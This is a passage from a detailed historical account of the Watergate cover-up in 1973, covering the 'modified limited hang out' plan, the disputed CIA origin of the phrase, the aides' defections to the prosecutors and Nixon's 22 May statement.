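Dean objected to publication because reporters would "go through the document day after day after day", and he warned that "every item can be a full day of quizzing". His example was the telephone call in which Ehrlichman learned of the burglary. Ehrlichman said he knew only that the Secret Service or a policeman had phoned. Dean imagined reporters asking Ziegler why the caller had chosen Ehrlichman and what Ehrlichman had done with the information.

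Nixon answered that Ziegler should refuse to comment while the committee was considering the matter. This would have meant returning to the silence that the report was supposed to end. Dean's solution, the confidential report, avoided the daily questions but made it harder for Nixon to win credit for openness.

Haldeman objected to another part of the plan, Ehrlichman's suggestion that Nixon could use the report to see "where the danger points are and where they aren't" and decide who, like Chapin, could safely testify. Haldeman replied that if they let one man testify because he was harmless and held another back because he was dangerous, "then you're saying the President was involved". Ehrlichman retreated, saying that by danger he meant only that a witness could be "provocative".

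Haldeman objected most strongly to the policy on executive privilege, which he told Nixon was "the only active step you've taken to cover up the Watergate". The White House had taken other steps, as Haldeman had explained that morning when he described how cash went from Strachan's safe to the defendants, but privilege was the one the public could see.

He accepted that Nixon had law and precedent on his side, but asked him to think of a man at home watching John Chancellor, the NBC newsreader, who would wonder, "If he's got no problem why doesn't he let them go and talk?" Mitchell added that the secrecy concerned Watergate, not Henry Kissinger or foreign affairs, where people might have accepted it.

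During this discussion Nixon described Mitchell's argument as using flexibility "in order to get on—with the coverup plan". According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Comparison of White House and Judiciary Committee Transcripts* (1974), the White House transcript has "in order to get off the coverup line", and that wording fits Mitchell's argument.

Nixon himself raised the hardest problem, which was that Sirica, who was to sentence the burglars the next day, might have the grand jury reopen the case and call Haldeman, Ehrlichman "and everybody else they didn't call before". He asked whether they would still go ahead if that happened. Ehrlichman said they would have to rest their defence on the report. "And the report says, 'Nobody was involved,'" he said, and they would have to "stay consistent with that".

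Ehrlichman had decided what the Watergate section would conclude before Dean had written any of it, and he was also proposing that the aides follow that conclusion when they testified under oath. The report was meant to make testifying less risky, but his proposal would have made it riskier. A witness before a grand jury would have had to either discredit the report by telling the truth or risk perjury by keeping to it.

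### "It's a modified limited hang out"

Late in the meeting Nixon asked Dean whether he had considered all the other possibilities. "You know the bodies," he said. He asked whether they really wanted to go this route now and "let it hang out, so to speak."

Dean began to say it was not really that. Haldeman said, "It's a limited hang out," and Dean repeated the words. Ehrlichman said, "It's a modified limited hang out." Nixon replied that the only question was whether the thing would be "hanging out publicly or privately".

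Ehrlichman usually gets the credit for the phrase, but he only added "modified" to Haldeman's "limited hangout." Nobody explained what "modified" meant. "Limited" fits the plan to release only some of the facts, and Nixon's reply suggests that he took the modification to be the choice between telling the public and telling the senators in confidence. Ehrlichman may just have been making fun of the jargon. His line does not appear in the White House's published transcript of the conversation.

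Dean told Nixon that the plan's most important benefit was that it would get him "up above and away from it". Nixon remembered that he had suggested much the same thing earlier and they had all rejected it. Dean said, to laughter, that they had changed their minds because of "the lack of alternatives, or a body", meaning that they had found neither a better plan nor anyone who could safely take the blame. Nixon decided that "at the very minimum we've got to have the statement", even though he could see that it might lead to further questions.

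The joking went on. Ehrlichman said that Mitchell was sorry to have sent the burglars in, "and that helps a lot". "You are very welcome, sir," said Mitchell. Haldeman said he was glad that "the others" had not been caught, and Nixon mentioned the ones they had sent to Muskie and other Democrats. These jokes don't prove there were other burglaries, but nobody in the room seems to have been surprised by the idea that Mitchell was responsible. The report they were planning would have left out his responsibility.

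Dean assured Nixon that if they offered everything short of a public session, "You're not hiding anything." Nixon then practised what he would tell the committee: "This is everything we know, Mr. Senator." Two days earlier, he had agreed with Haldeman that they should never claim their account was complete.

### Nixon and Mitchell alone

After Dean went to another office, Nixon talked to Mitchell about Sherman Adams, Dwight Eisenhower's chief of staff, who had resigned in 1958 after accepting gifts from a businessman. Nixon, who was then vice president, thought it had been a "very cruel thing" and did not want the same to happen over Watergate.

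Nixon told Mitchell, "I want you all to stonewall it, let them plead the Fifth Amendment." He would accept "cover-up or anything else" if it would "save the plan".

Then he qualified this, saying he would prefer that they "do it the other way", especially if the facts were going to come out anyway. The committee had plenty of witnesses to call, and he thought leaks and innuendo would produce a story "a hell of a lot worse" than they would get "by just letting it out there". He said that "the whole theory has been containment, as you know, John", but that they were now shifting.

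The word "containment" had been useful to the participants partly because it did not sound like a crime. American Heritage's *The Culture-Changing Words of Watergate* (1997), a glossary of the scandal's vocabulary, defines "contain" as "To obstruct justice". It quotes a 1975 article in which Dean said he would have thought Haldeman or Ehrlichman crazy if either had asked him to commit "a little crime". Instead, they talked about containing Watergate, and at first nobody thought of it as anything else.

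In the taped passage about stonewalling, Nixon first tells a possible defendant to refuse to answer, then says that he would rather let the facts out. Someone could therefore quote the passage either to prosecute him or to defend him.

But the "other way" that Nixon had discussed that afternoon was Dean's report, closed hearings and no testimony from Dean. He was choosing between silence and partial disclosure, and he could do both. The report would hold up only if the people who knew more than it contained kept quiet, so stonewalling could literally "save the plan".

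Mitchell agreed that the Senate committee would discover the facts and said the story was "going to come out no matter what". Nixon said, "And then it looks like I tried to keep it from coming out." Mitchell answered that this was why the statement had to go to the committee.

Their reasoning had a serious flaw, because if the committee was going to find out what had happened, it would also find out that Dean's report was wrong. An early admission might have won Nixon some goodwill from the senators, but an early denial that they later disproved would have hurt him more than saying nothing.

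Nixon seems to have seen it differently. He told Mitchell the purpose of the whole scenario was "to clean the Presidency", and that it should be "a God damned satisfactory answer". Mitchell said the senators would get "everything but the public spectacle".

### What the plan would have admitted and hidden

Dean never supplied a finished text of the Watergate section at the meeting, so its contents have to be inferred from what the five men said they wanted. They were prepared to disclose very little of what the White House had been keeping secret since 1972.

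| Secret | What the senators would have learned | What would have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The dirty tricks | Segretti's activities and probably Chapin's part in recruiting him | Probably Dean's efforts to conceal them |
| The approval of the burglary | That the White House staff had no part in it; possibly that Dean had recommended Liddy | Liddy's proposals to Mitchell, Colson's call to Magruder and Strachan's knowledge |
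| The payments to the defendants | Nothing, or that leftover campaign cash had gone back to the campaign | Kalmbach's and LaRue's deliveries, Haldeman's fund and Hunt's blackmail |
| The perjury | Nothing | The lies of Magruder, Porter and Krogh to the grand jury, whose testimony Dean was to cite |
| The president's part | That Nixon had asked his counsel for the facts and passed them on | His approval of using the CIA against the FBI, the discussions of clemency and his wish to pay Hunt |

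Only the first row contains a real admission, and it concerns the matter least connected with the burglary. The senators would have received either a general denial or nothing on the other four matters.

The denial also went beyond leaving things out. If Dean had described only Segretti's tricks, everything in the report might have been true, but Nixon and Ehrlichman also wanted him to clear the staff. A narrow statement that nobody at the White House had planned the break-in might have gone unchallenged for a time, though Colson's call to Magruder made even that doubtful. Any testimony about Strachan, Haldeman's fund or the payments would contradict Ehrlichman's broader claim that "Nobody was involved."

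### Was it CIA slang?

Many people believe that Nixon's men borrowed the term "limited hangout" from spies. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with American security clearances, calls it a "term of art in politics and among intelligence professionals". People usually cite Victor Marchetti for this, who spent 14 years at the CIA, the last three as a staff assistant to its director, Richard Helms, and became a critic of the agency.

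Marchetti (1978) defined the limited hangout in *CIA to Admit Hunt Involvement in Kennedy Slaying*, published in the weekly newspaper *The Spotlight* on 14 August 1978. He called it "spy jargon for a favorite and frequently used gimmick of the clandestine professionals". When these professionals lose their secrecy and can no longer use a false cover story, he wrote, they admit some of the truth, or even volunteer it, while holding back "the key and damaging facts". He added that the public is usually so interested in what it has learned that it "never thinks to pursue the matter further".

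Marchetti's long career at the CIA makes him a reasonable witness to how its officers talked. But he was writing more than five years after Haldeman used the phrase and four years after the transcripts appeared in print, so he could have picked it up from a newspaper.

His article contains other echoes of Watergate. He predicted that minor villains would "twist slowly in the wind", a phrase Ehrlichman had made famous when he used it about Gray in March 1973. He also wrote that Hunt's alibi had "come unstuck", as Ehrlichman had imagined the cover-up doing. "Come unstuck" is too common to be strong evidence, but "twist slowly in the wind" suggests that Marchetti had absorbed the language of the tapes and hearings, and he could have picked up "limited hangout" in the same way.

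Nobody seems to have found the phrase in a dictionary, memoir or CIA document from before 1973, which would settle the matter. Time's *Picnics and Wet Stuff*, a glossary of spy slang that seems to date from 1971, lists about two dozen terms, including "disinformation" but not "limited hangout". The omission is weak evidence, because such a short list would have missed plenty of real slang and CIA officers had orders not to use slang in public.

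The White House could have borrowed the phrase from elsewhere, as other Watergate terms were older than the scandal. "Deep-six", meaning to destroy evidence by throwing it into water, came from the navy, and *Word of the Month*, an online etymology column, traces "cover-up" to the criminal slang of the 1930s. None of the five men at the meeting had worked for the CIA, but they had all dealt with people who had, such as Hunt.

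The tapes suggest a simpler explanation. "Let it all hang out" was a popular expression of the 1960s, and Nixon liked it. On 13 March he had asked Dean about "the hang-out road", already turning the expression into a noun. In his dictated notes on 21 March, as transcribed by the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, he said that Dean "really, in effect, let it all hang out". The next afternoon he asked whether they wanted to "let it hang out, so to speak".

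Haldeman was answering that question. Dean had just begun to explain that the plan did not amount to letting everything hang out, and Haldeman finished the thought by calling it "a limited hang out", adding a restriction to an expression that implied full disclosure. Ehrlichman then qualified it further with "modified". The phrase makes sense as an improvised reply, and nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone was using a technical term.

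The 1960s expression explains every word Haldeman used, and there is evidence for it from the same people in the same week. The CIA derivation depends on one man's later account, though the tape cannot rule out that Haldeman knew the phrase as CIA slang and saw a chance to use it.

### Marchetti's article and Hunt's lawsuit

Marchetti introduced the definition to support a sensational prediction about a House committee's upcoming public hearings on the assassination of President Kennedy. He claimed that senior CIA officers had met in March 1978 and decided to stage a limited hangout at the hearings by "admitting" that Hunt had taken part in the conspiracy. He wrote that the agency was furious with Hunt for dragging it into Watergate and would sacrifice him to protect its clandestine services. He also described a 1966 CIA memorandum about the need to explain Hunt's presence in Dallas on the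 day of the murder.

The CIA made no such admission at the hearings. Hunt sued Liberty Lobby, the far-right organisation that published *The Spotlight*, and a Florida jury awarded him $650,000. Cotterell (1983), reporting for United Press International, put the paper's circulation at 350,000. He also noted that the American Civil Liberties Union, which usually supported liberal causes, had sided with Liberty Lobby because it feared that large awards would frighten reporters.

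The appeals court's opinion in *E. Howard Hunt, Jr., Plaintiff-appellee, v. Liberty Lobby* (Henderson, 1983) described how the article had reached print. The paper's editors relied mainly on Marchetti's reputation and his assurances about his sources. One of them wrote "Confirm this !" beside a paragraph about Hunt's alibi, but neither editor could clearly explain what he had then confirmed. Three CIA officials swore that they had searched the agency's files for memoranda about Hunt's whereabouts that day and found none. Liberty Lobby conceded at trial that Hunt had not been in Dallas.

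The appeals court overturned the award because of a flawed jury instruction. At a second trial, in February 1985, the jurors took three hours to find for *The Spotlight*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tabloid Linking of Hunt to Kennedy Death Not Libel*. Judge Kravitch, writing for the appeals court, upheld that verdict in 1987.

Liberty Lobby's victory did not establish that Marchetti's story was true. Hunt had accepted that he was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the article was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A publisher can win on that test even if the story is false. The case does not support the definition either. Marchetti did not testify at the first trial, and neither side deposed him for it, so no lawyer there could ask him where he had heard the phrase.

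But the lawsuit helped make the definition look official. Henderson quoted the article at length, which put Marchetti's words into a federal court opinion. A copy marked as a plaintiff's exhibit also ended up among the government's records on the Kennedy assassination, where the catalogue lists the CIA as its source.

Litwin (2025), in *Should We Believe Victor Marchetti?*, found an article that presented this copy as a leaked analysis of the CIA's plans. Litwin, who writes critically about Kennedy conspiracy theories, traced Marchetti's information to William Corson, a former Marine officer turned journalist, and to A. J. Weberman, who had co-written a book accusing Hunt. Corson later denied under oath that he was the source. Litwin concluded that the story of the memorandum was a hoax but could not say who started it. This casts more doubt on Marchetti's reporting than on his knowledge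 of office slang, but it is a good reason not to accept his account of the phrase's origin on his word alone.

### How the meaning changed

Marchetti also changed what the phrase implied. Haldeman and Ehrlichman had used it to describe how much they would release and to whom. They were far from certain that the disclosure would satisfy anyone. Ehrlichman had prepared an excuse in case the story was discredited, and Mitchell expected the committee to discover the truth.

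Marchetti described a limited hangout as a trick that usually worked because people lost interest once they had learned something new. He offered one supposed example, Frank Church's Senate investigation of the CIA in the mid-1970s, and claimed that the senators had learned only what the agency allowed. He gave no evidence of how the public had reacted.

Later writers have often shared his assumption. ClearanceJobs describes a harmless but sensational story that overshadows a more damaging one, after which the public "is mollified and moves on". Others use the phrase simply as an accusation. In the *Washington Post* in April 2002, the columnist Mary McGrory applied it to a statement by Pope John Paul II about sexual abuse by priests.

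A critic can call a disclosure limited only after noticing that something is missing, which means the tactic has failed with at least one person. The known cases leave out any partial disclosure that fooled everyone, so they cannot show how often the tactic succeeds, and Marchetti's "usually" was a guess.

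## 23 March to 30 April 1973: the participants stop protecting one another

The plan of 22 March depended on the seven convicted men keeping quiet while Dean wrote his report. American Heritage's *The Watergate Bursts* (1998) recounts that when Sirica took his seat to sentence them at ten the next morning, he announced a "preliminary matter" and read out a letter from James McCord. By that evening Nixon had dropped his offer to the Senate. Over the next five weeks, most of the men who had been protecting one another began trying to protect themselves.

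### McCord's letter

Sirica had sent McCord questions about the case through a probation officer. McCord (1973) complained in his reply, *James McCord's Letter To Judge John Sirica*, that he was "whipsawed". Senators or opposing lawyers might use his answers against him, but if he refused to answer he could expect "a much more severe sentence". Some of his family feared for his life if he talked. He was less worried than they were, but he expected retaliation.

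He then told Sirica that the defendants had come under "political pressure" to plead guilty and remain silent. He wrote that witnesses had committed perjury at the trial and had failed to identify others involved in the operation. He denied that it was a CIA operation, though he thought the Cuban burglars might have believed it was. He asked to see Sirica privately after the sentencing because he did not trust the FBI or Justice Department prosecutors. He had not told his own lawyers what he was writing.

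McCord's letter named nobody. The Ford Library's summary says he accused "high White House officials" of pressing the defendants to plead guilty, which is more than he wrote. The letter still undermined the Dean report, because Mitchell had argued on 22 March that the January trial gave Dean documents to rely on, and one of the men convicted at that trial was now telling the judge that the testimony was false.

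Time's *Judge John J. Sirica* attributes McCord's decision to the approaching Senate hearings, his conscience and Sirica's hints of severe sentences. McCord's letter supports at least the last of these reasons. Sirica postponed McCord's sentence. According to *Watergate Burglars Sentenced; McCord Letter Revealed*, he gave Hunt 35 years and the four remaining burglars 40 years each, but made these terms provisional on their cooperation. Liddy received six years eight months to 20 years.

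### One day later

Nixon was in Florida that day and spent the afternoon on Watergate with Haldeman, who telephoned the others for advice and recorded their answers in his diary (*H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, 1973). Mitchell said that Nixon should "hunker down" and that Dean should write the report, but that they should probably hold it back. Dean said McCord was most dangerous on what had happened after the arrests, because that raised the question of obstruction. Moore, the White House lawyer who had been helping Dean, worried about "what others might now do as things start unraveling", even if McCord was lying.

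By half past six Nixon had reversed the previous day's policy. He would take a hard line with the Senate on executive privilege and send his staff to the grand jury instead. He also wanted Haldeman to make sure Dean and Kleindienst offered Ervin nothing if they met him. This removed the central part of the plan, a bargain with the senators.

On 24 March Haldeman consulted William Rogers, the secretary of state, who had taken no part in the cover-up. Rogers thought Nixon could either hold his position and resist, or appoint an independent prosecutor and accept that "whoever is hurt, gets hurt". By Haldeman's account, Rogers thought the middle position, "we're pretty clean, but we've got to hold back a little", was "not tenable". He also advised against briefing Republican leaders, because telling them everything was all right and then holding things back did no good.

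### Dean at Camp David

Dean went to Camp David on 23 March. Nixon said that August that he had sent Dean there to write "a complete report on all he knew". Dean told the senators, according to the WPA Film Library's record of his testimony, that Nixon had told him to take his wife, relax for a couple of days and work out "where we go from here", and specifically not to write a report. Time's *How John Dean Came Center Stage* combines the two accounts, saying Nixon suggested a weekend away, after which Dean could stay on to write.

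The 22 March recording partly supports Nixon's account. The men did discuss having Dean write a report at Camp David, but they wanted one that left out much of what he knew.

Dean had drafted the section on Segretti before he left but never finished the one on Watergate. When Haldeman telephoned on 24 March, Dean was "going over all the options" and described one in which Nixon would send him to the grand jury to tell everything. He said they had been "bailing out everybody else" and now had to protect themselves. Haldeman wrote that Dean was loyal to Mitchell, more loyal to Nixon and "concerned about his own ass", so he wanted informal immunity. Dean still believed that his testimony would not hurt anyone in the White House.

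On 26 March the *Los Angeles Times* reported that McCord had told Senate investigators that Dean and Magruder knew about the burglary in advance. Haldeman asked Dean how he would feel about an announcement that Dean would appear before the grand jury without immunity. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Report on Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon*, Dean said he had no problem with appearing, but warned that he would contradict Magruder about the meetings with Liddy, and that the payments, Haldeman's cash fund and Hunt's threat were also "areas of concern", as the committee put it. Nixon dropped the announcement. That day Ziegler told reporters that the president had "absolute and total confidence in Dean".

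Dean, who was supposed to write the report, had become a suspect, and he was best placed to know that it would be false. If he signed it, he would add a written deception to the obstruction he already feared being charged with. He now wanted documents that would protect him. On 27 March Haldeman recorded that Dean had statements from Magruder and Mitchell saying Dean had known nothing in advance about the break-in, and that he was asking Liddy's lawyer for another.

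Ehrlichman later thought the trouble had begun even earlier, when four of them spent "a fruitless weekend" trying to agree on a statement and Dean "kept saying, 'You can't say that'". He told Nixon on 19 April, according to the Nixon Library's transcript, that this failure led to the president's talks with Dean, then to Camp David, and eventually to "cracking him".

In March Ehrlichman had wanted a report from Dean so that Nixon could claim to have relied on it. On 16 April, when Nixon and his aides were preparing an account of his conduct since March, Ehrlichman proposed using the report's absence as evidence of Nixon's good faith. Crediting Ziegler with the idea, he suggested that Dean had come down from Camp David and said, "I can't," and that this could be the "tip off" that made Nixon start investigating. That afternoon Nixon told Henry Petersen, the assistant attorney general supervising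 the prosecutors, that Dean's report "was accurate but it was not full", although Dean had not delivered one.

### The plan to blame Mitchell

On 26 March, Magruder told the campaign's lawyers that he believed the White House had put together Liddy's plan before the campaign saw it, probably on Haldeman's instructions. He also said that Mitchell had approved the plan after Strachan telephoned to say the president wanted it to go ahead. Dean thought Magruder was mixing up different events to protect himself, and the details reached Haldeman third-hand. But if Magruder repeated this story to a grand jury, he would implicate Haldeman.

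On 27 March Nixon, Haldeman and Ehrlichman discussed giving the prosecutors Mitchell instead. American Heritage quotes Haldeman as saying, "He is as high up as they've got," and Ehrlichman as answering, "He's the big enchilada." They hoped a former attorney general would satisfy the prosecutors and the investigation would stop there.

The White House needed Magruder to implicate Mitchell. Haldeman said he would advise Magruder to seek immunity and confess, and suggested he say, "I did it on my own motive. Nobody asked me to do it." But when Ehrlichman wondered whether the prosecutor would grant immunity, Haldeman said the prosecutor would "if he thought he was going to get Mitchell". A confession that blamed nobody else would protect the White House but give the prosecutor no reason to grant immunity. If Magruder named Mitchell to get it, he would have no particular reason not to name other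 superiors too.

At the same meeting Nixon told Ehrlichman to assure Kleindienst that nobody at the White House had known of the burglary beforehand, but to say there was a "serious question" about Mitchell. Ehrlichman was also to ask him for grand jury information, as something he owed Mitchell. Nixon was using Mitchell's name to obtain secret evidence while directing suspicion towards Mitchell.

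O'Brien, the campaign lawyer, told Dean that Mitchell planned to tell Magruder, "I ain't going to jail. You can make your own decision." Mitchell also warned Dean that a grand jury would not believe him because "your story doesn't jibe with mine". Dean took this as a hint to remember events as Mitchell did.

The White House approached Mitchell directly on 14 April. Ehrlichman suggested that Nixon confront Mitchell with a report, based on three weeks' work, showing that Mitchell was "guilty as hell". Ehrlichman later testified that he had conducted no investigation, and he never produced a formal report. Nixon preferred a gentler approach. In Time's *The Most Critical Nixon Conversations*, he wants Ehrlichman to tell Mitchell that this decision was harder for him than Cambodia and the bombing of Hanoi combined, and that he could not bring himself to talk to him about it.

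Mitchell turned Ehrlichman down and accused Dean of talking Magruder into lying to the grand jury. When Ehrlichman reported this to Nixon, the president said, "My God, Mitchell was there," and Ehrlichman agreed, according to the Nixon Library's transcript.

Mitchell had little reason to accept. He had already left the government and the campaign, so he had no job to save by cooperating. A confession would immediately expose him to prison. In return he could expect only Nixon's affection and an unspoken suggestion of clemency, which Nixon said that day was ridiculous to discuss for the moment. Mitchell also had a possible defence, because the main evidence against him came from Magruder, an admitted liar.

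### Magruder and Dean go to the prosecutors

Dean was the first to cooperate with the prosecutors. His cooperation is usually dated to 6 April, and the Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2009) lists "Dean's meeting with prosecutors" among the subjects of a conversation on 8 April. Magruder started talking to the prosecutors on 13 April. Haldeman's assistant Lawrence Higby telephoned him that day, told him that blaming the White House was not in his interest, and secretly recorded the call. Magruder conceded that Strachan had not specifically told him that Haldeman wanted Liddy's plan approved. Haldeman was delighted to have this on tape in case Magruder ever "gets off the reservation".

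| | Magruder | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| What he offered | A confession to perjury; evidence that Mitchell approved the operation and that Dean attended the planning meetings; an account of sending bugging material to Strachan | Evidence about the payments, Ehrlichman's alleged orders to destroy material from Hunt's safe and get Hunt out of the country, and Haldeman's role |
| What he wanted | A deal in exchange for a guilty plea | Immunity from prosecution |
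| What he got | A plea to conspiracy | No immunity from the prosecutors; later a plea to one count of conspiracy |

On 16 April, Petersen told Nixon that Dean's lawyer was also threatening to "try Ehrlichman, Haldeman, Nixon and this Administration" if the government prosecuted Dean. When Nixon asked whether that really included the president, Petersen said it did and called it "a goddamned poker game", according to Time.

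The prosecutors briefed Kleindienst in the early hours of 15 April, and he saw Nixon that afternoon. Kleindienst thought Nixon looked dumbfounded to learn that members of his administration were implicated. Nixon did not mention that Dean had told him much of it on 21 March. Petersen advised Nixon to ask for Haldeman's and Ehrlichman's resignations, but Nixon resisted.

Nixon wanted Petersen's information and promised on 16 April to keep it to himself. That evening Petersen told him that LaRue had confessed to obstruction of justice and had told Mitchell it was all over. The next morning Nixon asked Haldeman to make sure Kalmbach knew LaRue had "talked very freely". The House Judiciary Committee found that Nixon repeatedly passed on what he learned from Petersen to the men under investigation. He was still trying to help them keep their stories consistent, but by then the prosecutors had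 several witnesses who no longer wanted to protect the others.

### The incentive to talk first

A cover-up becomes harder to maintain as more people have to keep it. If ten people share a secret and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of staying silent throughout an investigation, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 60 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it falls to about 35 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure how likely Magruder was to stay silent.

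| People who know | All silent, if each has a 0.95 chance | All silent, if each has a 0.90 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The calculation assumes that one person's decision has no effect on anyone else's, which was plainly untrue of Watergate. According to Haldeman, Hunt's lawyer reported on 26 March that Hunt was shaky because he "saw McCord walking out free and thinks maybe it's his turn". Two days later Dean said that Hunt had testified for four hours under immunity and "created no problems for us", as Haldeman noted that evening. But by 14 April Hunt had decided to talk. In the Nixon Library's transcript, Ehrlichman explains that so many others were testifying that Hunt "wasn't really keeping any secrets".

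A second invented example allows for this. Suppose each of the ten has a 99 per cent chance of staying silent so long as nobody else talks, but only a 70 per cent chance once somebody has. The secret then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but if one person talks, the chance that the other nine all stay silent is only about 4 per cent. A group like this can look very secure and then collapse. That is closer to what happened in Watergate, where the main participants held together for nine months and then LaRue, Magruder, Dean and Hunt all began talking within about four weeks of Sirica reading McCord's letter.

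Each confession gave prosecutors facts they could use to challenge the remaining witnesses, which made another confession more likely. It also left those witnesses with less to offer prosecutors. Dean understood this by 27 March, when he suggested that they "beat Magruder to the punch on immunity" by getting it for him first. Colson understood it too, and on 17 April he told Ehrlichman that Dean must not get immunity, adding, "I'll take immunity first."

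Nixon could not easily offer witnesses more than the prosecutors could. Prosecutors could ask a court for immunity or accept a plea to a lesser charge, and a witness's lawyer could negotiate the terms in advance. Nixon could grant a pardon, but he could not openly promise one without committing a crime. Late on 14 April he wanted Ehrlichman to make Dean aware that "there's only one man that could restore him to the ability to practice law". "You don't tell him," he added, according to the Nixon Library's transcript. Dean would have had to trust a hint that Nixon might pardon him after he was convicted, if Nixon was still president.

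The prosecutors' offer also pushed witnesses to accuse people above them. Petersen was willing to consider immunity for Dean only if Dean could help convict more senior men. The White House, however, thought it could save its most senior men by giving up the ones below them. Anyone it gave up therefore had a grievance and testimony the prosecutors wanted.

### 17 April: the denials become "inoperative"

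On 16 April Nixon was relieved that the plan of 22 March had failed. "Thank God we didn't get out a Dean report," he said, according to Time. He was probably right, because he would have publicly endorsed a report that Dean was now contradicting to the prosecutors.

Nixon was inclined to say nothing, but Ehrlichman kept arguing for a statement until Nixon agreed. On the afternoon of 17 April Nixon announced that he had begun new inquiries on 21 March, after learning of serious charges, and that there had been major developments. He agreed to let his staff testify under oath before Ervin's committee, which he had refused to allow in open session a month earlier. He also said that no senior official should receive immunity.

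That last point was aimed at Dean. An hour earlier, Nixon had pressed Petersen not to give Dean immunity, arguing that it would look like a deal between friends. Petersen was also reluctant, because of Dean's rank. But he feared that prosecutors might be unable to convict Haldeman and Ehrlichman without Dean, as Time recounts.

Nixon and his aides may have made their own position worse. The next day Ehrlichman told Nixon that Dean had "one incentive to deliver against Bob and me", in exchange for immunity, and another "to deliver against you" if he did not take it. Nixon replied, "That's right", according to the Nixon Library's transcript. By the end of April Dean's negotiations with the prosecutors had broken down. He still had a strong reason to show that he had acted on other people's orders, and Nixon had the most authority to give them.

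Reporters asked Ziegler how the 17 April announcement fitted with his many earlier denials that anyone at the White House was involved. He said the new statement was the operative one and the earlier ones were "inoperative". American Heritage notes that he was in effect conceding that they had not been true. He withdrew ten months of denials without saying which were false or who had known, and this gave reporters good reason to wonder whether the new statement would later be withdrawn too.

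### 30 April: the departures

Gray resigned from the FBI on 27 April, after it emerged that he had destroyed papers from Hunt's safe. On 30 April Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Kleindienst resigned and Nixon dismissed Dean. That evening he addressed the country on television.

Nixon said that he had repeatedly asked whether members of his administration were involved and had received "repeated assurances that there were not". He said he had believed these assurances until March, when new information persuaded him that some of the charges might be true and that there had been an effort to hide the facts "both from the public, from you, and from me". He also said that on 21 March he had personally taken charge of finding out the truth.

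The speech closely matched Ehrlichman's fallback plan of 22 March, in which Nixon would act surprised and "fire A, B, C, and D". Four men, including Ehrlichman, had now gone. Nixon admitted for the first time that a cover-up had taken place, but presented himself as one of its victims.

The House Judiciary Committee later called the statement false. By 21 March Nixon had discussed paying Hunt and had told his aides how to avoid answering a grand jury's questions. He had since withheld what he knew from Kleindienst and Petersen and helped witnesses prepare their stories. But in April 1973 the public had little direct evidence of this. Dean could supply some of it, and he had now lost his job without getting immunity from prosecutors.

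## May to July 1973: Nixon's statement, the Senate hearings and Dean's testimony

Nixon's speech of 30 April did not end the questions about his own part in Watergate. A Gallup poll shortly afterwards found that 45 per cent of adults approved of his performance, down 23 points in three months and the lowest figure of his presidency to that point. Ervin's committee opened its public hearings on 17 May. Five days later Nixon issued a written statement of about 4,000 words, in which he admitted much more than he and his aides had been willing to in March and flatly denied seven charges.

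### The statement of 22 May

Time reported that Nixon planned the statement on the presidential yacht with Ziegler and Alexander Haig, his new chief of staff. They chose a legal text over another televised speech because it would give them a framework for answering the questions that were sure to follow. Six men drafted it and took each section to Nixon for approval. One of them said they had wanted "the best recollections of what the President knew".

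Nixon had tapes of his conversations with Dean, so he did not have to rely on memory. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 439-22* (1973), a log of a recording from 21 May, lists the subjects that came up while he and Ziegler worked on the wording of his statement. They include funds for the defendants, his talk with Dean on 21 March and Hunt's demand for money. In the statement, he denied having known about the funds before his own investigation and did not mention Hunt's demand.

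The House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information Submitted on Behalf of President Nixon* (1974) reprints the full text. Nixon began with three security operations that he said had become "entangled" in the case:

- **Wiretaps.** Between 1969 and February 1971 the government ran fewer than 20 wiretaps to find out who was leaking foreign policy secrets. Nixon said he had authorised the whole programme. The White House had earlier denied tapping reporters' telephones.
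- **The 1970 intelligence plan.** Nixon had approved a plan that included "breaking and entering, in effect" against certain targets. He withdrew his approval five days later because J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected.
- **The Special Investigations Unit.** This was the official name of the Plumbers. Nixon said he had told Krogh to find out all he could about Ellsberg's associates and motives, but had not known of or authorised any illegal methods.

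Nixon's most important admission was that he had told Haldeman and Ehrlichman to make sure the FBI's investigation exposed neither unrelated CIA operations nor the Plumbers. Time noted that as recently as 30 April he had assured the country that there were no limits on the inquiry. He now said that he had limited it himself for national security reasons, and that others might have gone beyond his directives in order to hide their own involvement.

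In March, Nixon and his aides had planned to leave out what the White House had done. In May, he admitted some of it but gave a false reason for it. He had little choice but to admit that Haldeman and Ehrlichman had intervened, because several CIA and FBI officials already knew, but very few people knew why he had ordered the intervention.

The national security explanation also suited Haldeman and Ehrlichman. Some Justice Department officials thought the two men could now answer an obstruction charge by saying they had followed a presidential order. Nixon was giving these former aides a reason to support his story, though in April he had given Dean good reason to testify against him.

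Time magazine immediately pointed out a weakness in Nixon's explanation. If he had feared exposing a CIA operation, he could have asked Helms, the agency's director, whether the CIA was involved. According to the magazine, Helms had already assured Gray that the investigation could not hurt the CIA, and had told Haldeman and Ehrlichman the same.

Nixon also softened Gray's telephone warning of 6 July 1972 about White House staff using the CIA and the FBI. In Nixon's version, Gray "suggested that the matter of Watergate might lead higher", which sounds like a warning about who was behind the burglary. Gray had complained of interference with the investigation, and Nixon himself had approved that interference. Gray remembered a slight pause before Nixon answered.

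Finally, Nixon gave up executive privilege for testimony about possible crimes. Time argued that this was no great sacrifice, since no president could properly claim the privilege over knowledge of a crime. But Nixon had spent months defending the privilege, and his former aides could now describe their conversations with him.

### The seven denials

Nixon said he could state his denials "categorically". Later evidence, mostly from his own recordings, undermined most of them.

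| What Nixon denied | How the denial fared |
|---|---|
| Knowing about the Watergate operation in advance | Nobody has disproved it |
| Taking part in the cover-up or knowing of it | False: he approved using the CIA against the FBI on 23 June 1972 and praised Dean's containment on 15 September |
| Authorising or knowing of any offer of clemency | Doubtful: he recalled telling Colson that they would take Hunt's troubles "into consideration" |
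| Knowing, before his own investigation, of efforts to fund the defendants | Doubtful: on 21 March 1973 he brought up the "Cuban Committee" himself, and he then urged Dean to pay Hunt |
| Trying to implicate the CIA | False in substance: he approved a plan to have the CIA halt the FBI's inquiry |
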